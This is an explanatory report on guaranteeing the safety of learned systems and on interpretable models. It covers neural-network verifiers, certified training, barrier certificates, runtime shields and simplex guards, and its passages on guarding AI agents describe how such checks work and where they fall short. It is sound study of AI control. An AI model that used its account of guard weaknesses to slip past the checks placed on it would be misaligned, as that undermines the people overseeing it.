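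Better frontier models can also design better uncertified controllers, so a certified controller would now have to compete with stronger alternatives than Dalrymple had in mind in 2024. Even if proofs took no time or money to produce, the certified controller could still perform worse, because it would have to avoid actions that are probably safe but that nobody can prove safe.

Cancelling a two-year effort to adapt models was therefore reasonable, but abandoning the comparison was a loss. A small team with off-the-shelf models might have been able to build a certified controller for one simulated grid and compare it with the best uncertified one. ARIA's cybersecurity projects typically involve two to four people, so an experiment of that size would have fitted its budget.

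### Tests still under way

The sceptical claim about adoption now has the clearest test of the three. ARIA says the programme's "ultimate test of success" is whether infrastructure operators and others use verified components. It judges applicants partly on their deployment plans, introduces them to possible users and may give extra money to teams ready to move faster.

The programme is now a less direct test of whether bounded AI can compete with unconstrained AI, however. In most of these projects, AI helps write the software and the proof, but the finished product need not contain any AI. If a hospital installs a verified firewall, that shows some demand for proofs, but the hospital has not chosen bounded AI over unconstrained AI. The work on containing AI agents is closer to the original question. If a proof limits which files and networks an agent can reach, the agent and its container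 could together count as a bounded system.

The programme still partly tests the claim that nobody can specify real-world safety. ARIA's tools are meant to describe physical systems as well as software, and the theory projects continue, but the funded demonstrations now concentrate on software, where specification is easiest. Each red-team exercise will provide some evidence, because if the red team breaks a component whose proof is valid, the specification must have missed something or an assumption must have been false.

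The claim about economic competitiveness has no direct test. The sprints will show how much a small team can verify in six weeks, which will help indicate how much work a guarantee takes. Ammann also wants users to be able to compare the results with existing products, so users may learn whether verified software is slower or harder to maintain. None of this would show how much performance is lost by making a learned controller provable.

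Ammann still hopes to extend the work, as the tools mature, to energy, transport and medical devices, including systems in which a verified backup takes over from the main controller. She has left open whether to issue another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so any team chosen through that call would have less than a year to build a certified controller and compare it with an ordinary one.

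## What does a guarantee cost a learned system in size, performance and computing?

Developers can obtain a guarantee for a learned system in three ways. They can prove a property of a finished neural network, but so far this works only for networks far smaller than a frontier model. They can train a network so that proofs about it are more likely to succeed, but this raises the error rate on a standard image test from about 6% to 15% or more. Or they can leave the network unproved and check each action before it takes effect. The check took about two milliseconds for a small group of robots, but such checks also block some harmless actions.

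### Proving a property of a finished network

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. The user gives a verifier a set of inputs, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph, and an output that must never occur. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the set produces that output.

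The set usually contains too many inputs to test individually, so verifiers use *bound propagation*, which follows a range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x, another computes 1 − x, and the network adds the two. The true output is always 1, and the owner wants a proof that it never exceeds 1.6. Plain intervals put each neuron's output between 0 and 1, and therefore their sum between 0 and 2. The proof fails because the intervals don't record that one neuron's output is low whenever the other's is high.

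*Branch-and-bound* fixes this by splitting the input range. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron gives at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The other half has the same limit, which completes the proof. A proof that the output never exceeds 1.01 would need 100 pieces. A network with five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, would need ten billion.

The best verifiers propagate linear formulas instead of plain intervals. In this example, they would add x to 1 − x and get exactly 1 without splitting. But no single linear formula is exact for a neuron whose total could be either positive or negative, because its output has a kink at zero. The verifier encloses the kink between straight lines, and if the bound is too loose, it treats the two cases separately. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice,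 good bounds make splitting unnecessary for most neurons.

The general verification problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), this is why verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, which means they may fail to prove a true property, though they never approve a false one.

### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

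An annual competition shows what these methods can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. The table counts a problem as solved if the tool either proved the property or found an input that violates it.

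| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9m to 1.8m | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5m to 3.8m | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
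| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138m | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but each of its 18 properties concerns small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify, partly because a transformer contains more kinds of nonlinear operation and partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest problems. For the traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

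Verification has become much faster on small networks. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days for each property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems, with a limit of under two minutes per problem. AI has also made verifiers easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, and it came second in the verifier competition with 97% as many points as the winner.

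These tools don't yet provide everything a bounded system needs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The tools also generally produce no proof certificate, so users have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

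Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

### Training a network for provability

Bounds usually get looser from layer to layer, so a verifier often can't prove a property of an ordinary network even when it is true. *Certified training* addresses this while the network is still learning. For each training image, the program propagates intervals through the network to calculate how low the correct answer could score if someone altered the image within set limits. It then adjusts the weights to improve that worst case. The best recent methods combine this with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on the most damaging alterations an attack can find.

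Researchers usually compare methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An allowed change of 2/255 means every colour value in an image may move by up to two of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's classification stays correct under every allowed change.

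In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. The first network in each pair was trained only adversarially, and the second learned partly from the first and partly from interval bounds. The table also includes two similar networks from the competition and an ordinary ResNet-18, whose test error appears in *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026).

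| Network | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | None | 94.2% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training only | 2/255 | 88.7% | About 0% |
| Certified, Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Certified, competition | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 8/255 | 73.6% | About 0% |
| Certified, Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
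| Certified, competition | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The zeros are estimates, made after a verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the competition's network reached 85.4% ordinary accuracy at 2/255, but its certified accuracy was 60.3%.

The competition's main certified networks make nearly three times as many errors as ResNet-18 at 2/255 and over seven times as many at 8/255, partly because their design is simpler. The fairer comparison is within each of Melis and colleagues' pairs, where provability reduced ordinary accuracy by 9 percentage points at 2/255 and 20 at 8/255.

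The certified network did slightly worse than the adversarially trained one against a strong set of known attacks at 2/255, getting 68% of images right compared with 72%. But the proof guarantees that, for 65% of the images, no attack within that limit can succeed, whether known or unknown.

Progress has been slow for larger changes. At 8/255, a well-tuned version of the original interval method from 2018 has a certified accuracy of 35.3%, half a point below Melis and colleagues' result. SortNet, a specialised design that limits how quickly its output can change, reaches 40.4%, though its ordinary accuracy is only 54.8%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also conclude that progress at this level has stalled. They warn that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images, which inflates the scores. The results were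 always worse when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images.

A guarantee reduces performance much less on easier tasks. In recognizing handwritten digits, Melis and colleagues' certified network had an ordinary accuracy of 99.3% and a certified accuracy of 98.5%, while its adversarially trained counterpart had an ordinary accuracy of 99.5%. Because the loss depends heavily on the task, figures for photographs may be a poor guide to the loss for a controller that reads a few sensors.

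### Learned certificates for controllers

A controller has to stay safe over a long series of actions, so a safety proof must cover the whole series, not just one input. A *barrier function* makes this possible by assigning a number to each state of the system. The number must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or less at the start, and the controller must never move the system from zero or less to a positive value. If these three conditions hold, the system can never become unsafe. For the water tank whose valve opens only at readings of 9.5 metres or less, the level minus 9.8 metres is a barrier function, provided the level starts at or below 9.8 metres.

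For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn the function. As in the gatekeeper workflow, the developers add each counterexample to the training data until the verifier proves that none is left. The proof covers every state in the chosen region, so the controller needs no checks while it runs.

If chance affects the system, developers can instead use a *supermartingale*, a function that never goes below zero and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose it equals 1 at the start and at least 1,000 in every unsafe state. The function would have to grow at least a thousandfold for the system to reach an unsafe state. Because its expected value never rises, the probability of that is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the system runs. Guaranteed-safe AI requires this kind of numerical limit on harm.

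Learned certificates have so far handled only small systems. The competition's control tasks had between two and six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The best tools settled all 12 cases, finding six certificates valid and six broken. A separate set of 80 problems, about keeping a small drone stable, used a network with only 275 parameters, yet just two of the 13 tools settled them all. To keep these problems manageable, the designers replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network, so the proofs apply to an approximation of the drone.

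*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) explains that methods based on logical solvers scale poorly to large neural networks, while methods that divide up the possible states scale poorly to many variables. If each variable has 100 divisions, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. A national power grid has thousands of variables, so its builders would have to divide it into small parts or describe it much more simply.

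### Guarding an unproved network

A *shield* is a program that sits between a controller and the world and blocks unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) builds one from a model of only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. The model lists the possible states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A verifier uses the model to calculate how risky each critical decision is. The shield keeps the risk low while a learning program works out how to score well with the remaining actions.

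Most shields either permit or reject an action, which assumes that the true state is known. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes a shield for noisy sensors that makes safer actions more likely instead of banning the others. This lets the developer balance reward against safety, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a ban.

Another kind of guard, known as simplex, relies on a verified backup controller like the one in ARIA's plan. Proving that the backup is safe can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. At each step:

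1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands, which should bring the system to a condition where it can stay safe indefinitely. A car might pull over and stop, for example.
3. A decision module simulates the whole plan. If sensors or conditions are uncertain, it calculates every state the system could reach.
4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it approved.

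The system must start with a safe plan and can replace a plan only with one that has passed the check, so a safe plan is always available, even if both controllers are badly designed. The guarantee still depends on the decision module and its world model.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that had to cross a circle without colliding. With seven robots and 28 state variables, a check took 1.5 milliseconds when sensor readings were uncertain and 2 milliseconds under outside disturbances. The robots received a new command every 300 milliseconds, so the check used less than 1% of the available time. In a harder test with 12 robots, the guard overrode the main controller ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

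They also simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose collision-avoidance networks were known to be imperfect. Two of three aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other without the guard, but with it no two came closer than 1,602 feet, and the required minimum was 1,500. The guard also kept 15 aircraft apart in a system with 240 state variables, far more than current learned certificates can handle. However, the check and the flight used the same simulation, so the experiment could not test what happens when the world model is wrong.

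A slow check reduces performance but not safety. On an ordinary laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the same laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it would need about eight seconds to check a 30-second plan, but the aircraft need a new command every two seconds. They would keep following an old plan, which could take them well off course, until a check finished in time.

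A guard can also be too cautious. One that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem, but the aircraft would circle forever. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real guards fall short of this ideal. The paper reports distances and computing times but does not measure how much extra time or fuel the detours use.

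### One controller run in three ways

A made-up example shows where the losses come from. Suppose a neural network controls the valve of the ten-metre tank, and the owner wants the tank as full as possible. Opening the valve usually raises the water level by 0.05 metres a minute but can raise it by 0.2. The sensor is usually right but can be off by 0.1 metres.

Without a guard, the network opens the valve at readings up to 9.9 metres, because it has learned that this nearly always works. A guard adds the worst sensor error and the fastest inflow to the reading and blocks the valve from opening if the total exceeds ten metres, so the valve can open only at readings up to 9.7 metres.

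For a fully certified version, the developers must prove that the network itself shuts the valve at every reading above 9.7, whatever the time of day, recent demand or other inputs. Because the verifier's bounds are loose, they train the network to leave a margin. Suppose the trained network shuts the valve above 9.5.

| | Free | Guarded | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level under usual conditions | 9.95 m | 9.75 m | 9.55 m |
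| Highest level in the worst case | Overflows | 10.0 m | 9.8 m |
| Extra work each minute | None | One check | None |
| Extra work for a new network | None | None | Retraining and a new proof |

The owner loses 2% of the water with the guard and 4% with full certification. If one check in ten took longer than a minute, the guard would keep the valve shut for those minutes and the tank would take 11% longer to fill. The owner could recover some of the loss by buying a sensor accurate to 0.02 metres, which would raise the guard's threshold from 9.7 to 9.78 without any change to the network.

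### One-off costs and costs on every action

A guard needs a world model and a reliable checking program, and its builders do most of that work once. After that, checking each action takes a little computing, and the guard sometimes makes the system miss an opportunity. The guard doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the owner can install a better network without proving anything new. This is a great advantage when frontier models improve every few months, because a guarded system can immediately use a controller designed by the newest one.

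A certified controller's proof, by contrast, covers every state in advance and adds no computation to each action, but each new network needs another proof. Full certification therefore suits cheap devices that rarely change and make the same kind of decision millions of times. It is also useful when there is no time to check each action.

Image classifiers fit neither pattern well. Certified accuracy is measured on a set of test images, and a proof about one image doesn't cover any other, so the verifier has to run again for each new image that needs a guarantee. A simple interval check takes roughly twice the computing of an ordinary answer, but the harder proofs behind the best published scores can take minutes. Even a successful proof shows only that small changes to the image would not alter the answer, because the correct answer for a new image is not yet known.

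Research also takes more computing when proofs are hard. The competition's six certified networks produced 60,000 problems for α,β-CROWN, which failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. Those failed attempts took over 800 hours of computing. Kaulen and colleagues cut the total verification time for one training method from 1,311 hours to 208 by stopping work on any image after 100 seconds, and their comparison of the best networks stayed the same. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images.

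### When a guarantee improves performance

A guarantee sometimes helps a system do its job. In Jansen and colleagues' experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man and with service robots, learning programs with a shield needed orders of magnitude fewer practice rounds than those without one. A shielded program can use its practice to learn how to score points instead of discovering by repeated failure which moves are disastrous.

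A precise guard can also replace an unnecessarily large safety margin. When Mehmood and colleagues sent four aircraft across a circle, the unguarded collision-avoidance system was safe but made them turn so early that they stayed 5,342 feet apart. With the guard, they flew much closer to their intended routes and passed 1,600 feet apart, still above the 1,500-foot minimum. The guard could calculate how much room the aircraft needed, so it intervened only when necessary.

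Certified training occasionally helps too. On handwritten digits, Melis and colleagues' certified network classified 94.6% of images correctly under attacks that could change the images substantially, compared with 93.8% for the adversarially trained network used to train it. These gains all come from tasks with a compact model or simple images. They support ARIA's hope that a certified controller could beat an ordinary one in a narrow domain, but they give little reason to expect the same for general-purpose AI.

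### Why the methods do not reach language models

None of these methods can prove that an open-ended language model is safe. One obstacle is the number of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to a model's answers may have to try every prompt. A proof is practical only if the allowed prompts have a structure that the verifier can use, such as a simple grammar.

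The same paper argues against forcing a model's output to change only gradually with its input. That constraint would tighten bounds, but it would also weaken the sharp shifts of attention that a language model needs to follow exact procedures.

Researchers have certified small parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on the attention patterns in single early layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using five samples of text. Each sample took about a second in the first layer. Such results may help researchers understand how the model works, but they don't limit what it can write.

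Another option is to verify a small filter in front of the model. One set of competition problems used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, designed to recognise medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gave the right answer for every point in a box around the sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, but in 61% of them it found a point that the classifier got wrong. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box and be misclassified.

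A guard on a language model's actions is more promising. A program can check that an AI agent never writes outside a certain folder, because the rule is easy to state and the computer controls every attempt to write a file. The guard would work the same way with a much larger model, but it would not stop the agent from giving its user bad advice.

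## Must an interpretable model be less accurate than a black box?

An interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box when the data form a table of meaningful facts, such as age or income, and chance strongly affects the outcome. On images, speech and language, neural networks that nobody fully understands are clearly more accurate. Since 2025, the best black boxes have also been more accurate on tables.

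Interpretability is an earlier example of a constraint that people wanted to increase trust but expected to reduce performance. Researchers have compared interpretable and black-box models on hundreds of datasets, so the evidence is much better than for certified controllers, where ARIA cancelled the direct test.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A black box is a model that people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that lets people follow its actual calculation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a scoring system for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release:

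| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, for a risk of 11.9%. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

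An algorithm chose both the facts and the points in the table, though the result looks like a rule of thumb. It minimised the prediction error plus a penalty for each fact used, and the points for each fact had to be a whole number between −10 and 10. With 20 candidate facts there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scoring systems, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them.

The alternative is to keep the black box and add an explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten. The explanation can also mislead when its predictions match the black box's. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS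 may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. Her argument relies on Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

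The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. For example, *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* generated 350 nearly optimal models of reoffending from the same six yes-or-no facts.

Each possible model can be treated as a point in a space where models that make similar predictions are close together. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a fixed distance. Then a Rashomon set that contains a ball of that radius must also contain a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which researchers can prove that such a model exists before they look for it.

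Noise tends to make the Rashomon set large. Suppose 70% of people with a certain record reoffend, and nothing in the data separates them from the other 30%. No model, however complex, can then be right about this group more than 70% of the time. A complex model may do worse, because it can fit chance patterns in the training data.

Images differ from noisy data because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language for this reason. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses the same reasoning to explain why simple models built afterwards to explain a black box lose accuracy. A black box's answers contain no noise, so noise doesn't limit how far a complex model can outperform a simple imitator.

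The argument suggests that a good simple model probably exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. It also depends on how much worse a model can be and still count as "equally good". A loss of two percentage points is acceptable to some users and not to others. Part of the dispute is about what "simple" means. Breiman mostly meant linear models and an early kind of decision tree, while Rudin includes more flexible models that still fit on a sheet of paper.

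Readable models can also help people improve the data. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms it tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The power company's engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

### Reoffending and credit

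COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a competing model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), rule lists from CORELS were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test samples. A later study, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found accuracies of 65% for COMPAS, 68% for a standard statistical model and 64% for members of the public. Always predicting "no arrest" would be right about 52% of the time.

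People are also less likely to make mistakes when applying the three rules. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin believes it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts did not need 130 factors or a secret formula, but it does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning.

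Credit scoring provides a better test. Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, replied to Breiman in 2001 that his interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman dismissed this as an exception. In 2018, the company's Explainable Machine Learning Challenge asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin, who was on that team and so isn't a neutral judge, reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. Hoadley had independently found much the same.

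### Explainable boosting machines against boosted trees

The most widely tested modern interpretable models are additive. They predict an outcome y from features x₁ to xₙ with a sum:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The user can plot each f as a curve. The curve for age might show risk falling until 40 and then levelling off, a pattern that a straight line could not show. But a purely additive model misses interactions, such as two drugs that are dangerous only in combination.

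An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds these curves from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the remaining error. It works through the features one at a time and then adds selected pairs. Ordinary boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, can combine many features in each tree, so users can't separate the features' effects. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation for the InterpretML software, EBMs are often as accurate as the best black boxes.

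TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, tests that claim. The table combines its first results, in *TabArena* (2025), with the October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. The gap to the best is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower on each dataset, averaged across datasets.

| Method | Elo, June 2025 | Gap to best | Elo, October 2026 | Gap to best |
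|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, default settings | 1202 | 16.0% | 1192 | 22.2% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1229 | 12.4% | 1209 | 20.8% |
| EBM, tuned | 1292 | 14.4% | 1254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1532 | 8.3% | 1411 | 17.1% |
| Top-rated method | 1569 | 6.4% | 1957 | 4.4% |

With default settings, EBMs nearly tie with XGBoost. Tuning, which here includes combining several versions of a model, helps the boosted trees much more than it helps EBMs. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 rating points means winning about 91% of comparisons. Tuned LightGBM's lead in October therefore implies that it beats a tuned EBM on about 71% of datasets. The top-rated method would beat the tuned EBM on about 98%.

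These wins can be small. Suppose an EBM compares a borrower who defaults with one who repays, and ranks the defaulter as riskier 90% of the time. A model with 20.6% less error would do so about 92% of the time. That difference may matter a great deal to a bank with millions of customers, but hardly at all to a small clinic that wants to understand its predictions.

EBMs also need more computing to train. In the 2025 results, tuning an EBM took about three times as long as tuning LightGBM, though the finished EBM made predictions 13 times faster. A developer does this extra computing only once, as with the proof for a certified controller.

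The gap between tuned EBMs and the best methods grew from 14.4% to 20.6% in 16 months. Part of this growth arose because the leaderboard now has more than twice as many methods, so the best result on each dataset is picked from a larger set. Part also reflects real progress in tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train on many tables in advance and then apply to new ones. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex networks hadn't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The new results count against a broad version of that claim, although an average over 51 datasets doesn't show how the methods performed on the noisiest ones.

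Other comparisons had similar results. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *XNNTab* (2025), the best interpretable model came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of seven datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the seventh, it scored 0.878, compared with 0.942 for XGBoost and 0.476 for a simple linear model.

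Choosing the right interpretable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. A developer may therefore have to try several, and the methods that search most extensively for a short model take much longer to train.

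A black-box model can be made partly interpretable with little loss of accuracy. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a modified foundation model predicts by taking a weighted average of the known outcomes of similar cases, and users can see each case's weight. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original model's. But a neural network still determines which cases are similar, so users can inspect only the final averaging step.

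### Images and concept bottlenecks

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be inaccurate and unhelpful. Researchers instead train a neural network to find meaningful parts of the image and restrict how it uses them. Rudin's colleagues built a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on, though harder to train.

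A *concept bottleneck model* tightens the restriction. One part estimates concepts that people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape, and another predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A user who sees that the model has misjudged the beak shape can correct it and get a new prediction.

Accuracy suffers if the list of concepts omits something useful. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2020, found that it did about as well as ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays but made more mistakes identifying birds. Later designs add an unlabeled channel for whatever the named concepts leave out. This can recover the lost accuracy, but the more a model relies on that channel, the less users can understand it. People also have to label the concepts in the training data, which costs money even when accuracy is unaffected.

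### Interpretable language models

The largest attempt to build interpretability into a language model is Steerling-8B, from the start-up Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them. They placed a concept bottleneck just before the model's output. The score for each possible next word is the sum of contributions from named concepts and an unlabelled remainder, so a user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

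Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computing to train. Because the training and data also differ, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. The team's smaller experiments are a better test because they compare models trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing. The module caused a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% in a frontier model.

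One reader objected in *Steerling-8B*, a discussion of the release, that training a model to match labels might make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its output. The design partly addresses this, because the model adds the concepts' contributions into its output. But a concept labelled "medicine" could carry information that its name doesn't suggest, and the large network that selects which concepts to activate remains a black box.

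If the fixed penalty holds at larger scales, even frontier models could be made interpretable in this limited way with only a small penalty. Nobody has tested that, and Steerling-8B is less than a twentieth of the size of GPT-3.

### Did buyers choose the interpretable model?

Institutions often did not choose an interpretable model, even when it was equally accurate and free. US courts have consulted COMPAS risk scores for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*, although COMPAS predicts reoffending no better than untrained online workers. Rudin blames the business model. A company can charge for a secret score, but nobody would pay for a licence to use three published rules. The company also doesn't suffer the consequences of a wrong prediction, which can keep someone in prison for years.

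In medicine, by contrast, scoring systems are widely used. Doctors have written hundreds of them, and can add up the points themselves and adjust for facts the score leaves out. In credit, Fair Isaac built a business on interpretable scorecards. Breiman conceded that this was "a sellable item" for clients who wanted to know what was going on. Interpretable models therefore sell where the person who relies on the prediction also wants to understand it.

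Regulation has helped interpretable models less than one might expect. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and a scorecard makes these easy to find because the lender can see where the applicant lost points. But the law doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable. Fair Isaac evidently thought black boxes with explanations were worth pursuing, since its 2018 challenge asked for them. Rudin has a similar complaint about the European Union's data protection law, which she reads as requiring an explanation without making clear that the explanation must be faithful to the model.

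Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. To replace the lost licence fees, someone could pay the developer a lump sum and publish the model. Her milder proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Buyers would then know how much accuracy they gain from the black box, and sellers would have to try interpretable models.

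### What carries over to bounded systems

The Rashomon argument can apply to constraints other than readability. If thousands of controllers run a power grid about equally well, some of them may also be easy to verify, and a developer who finds one gives up little performance. This is most plausible where engineers already know the structure of the task, as in the narrow domains that ARIA first looked for. Image classifiers lose accuracy when developers train them for provability, which suggests that models that are both good and provable can be much rarer elsewhere.

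Noise helps a simple predictor compete with a complex one, because neither can predict chance events. But it makes a bounded controller more cautious, as sensor error did in the water tank.

An interpretable model also comes with no guaranteed limit on the harm it causes. Anyone can read the three-rule list and object to it, but it is wrong about a third of the time, and both it and COMPAS wrongly predict arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones.

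Small interpretable models are at least easy to verify. The five-line scoring system allows at most 18 combinations of facts, so a program could check them all instantly and prove, for example, that another arrest never lowers the score. But that system makes a single prediction and leaves the decision to a person. An AI agent that acts for hours can reach far more situations than any program could list, even if people can read every rule it follows.

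## What did seL4 and CompCert cost, and who uses them?

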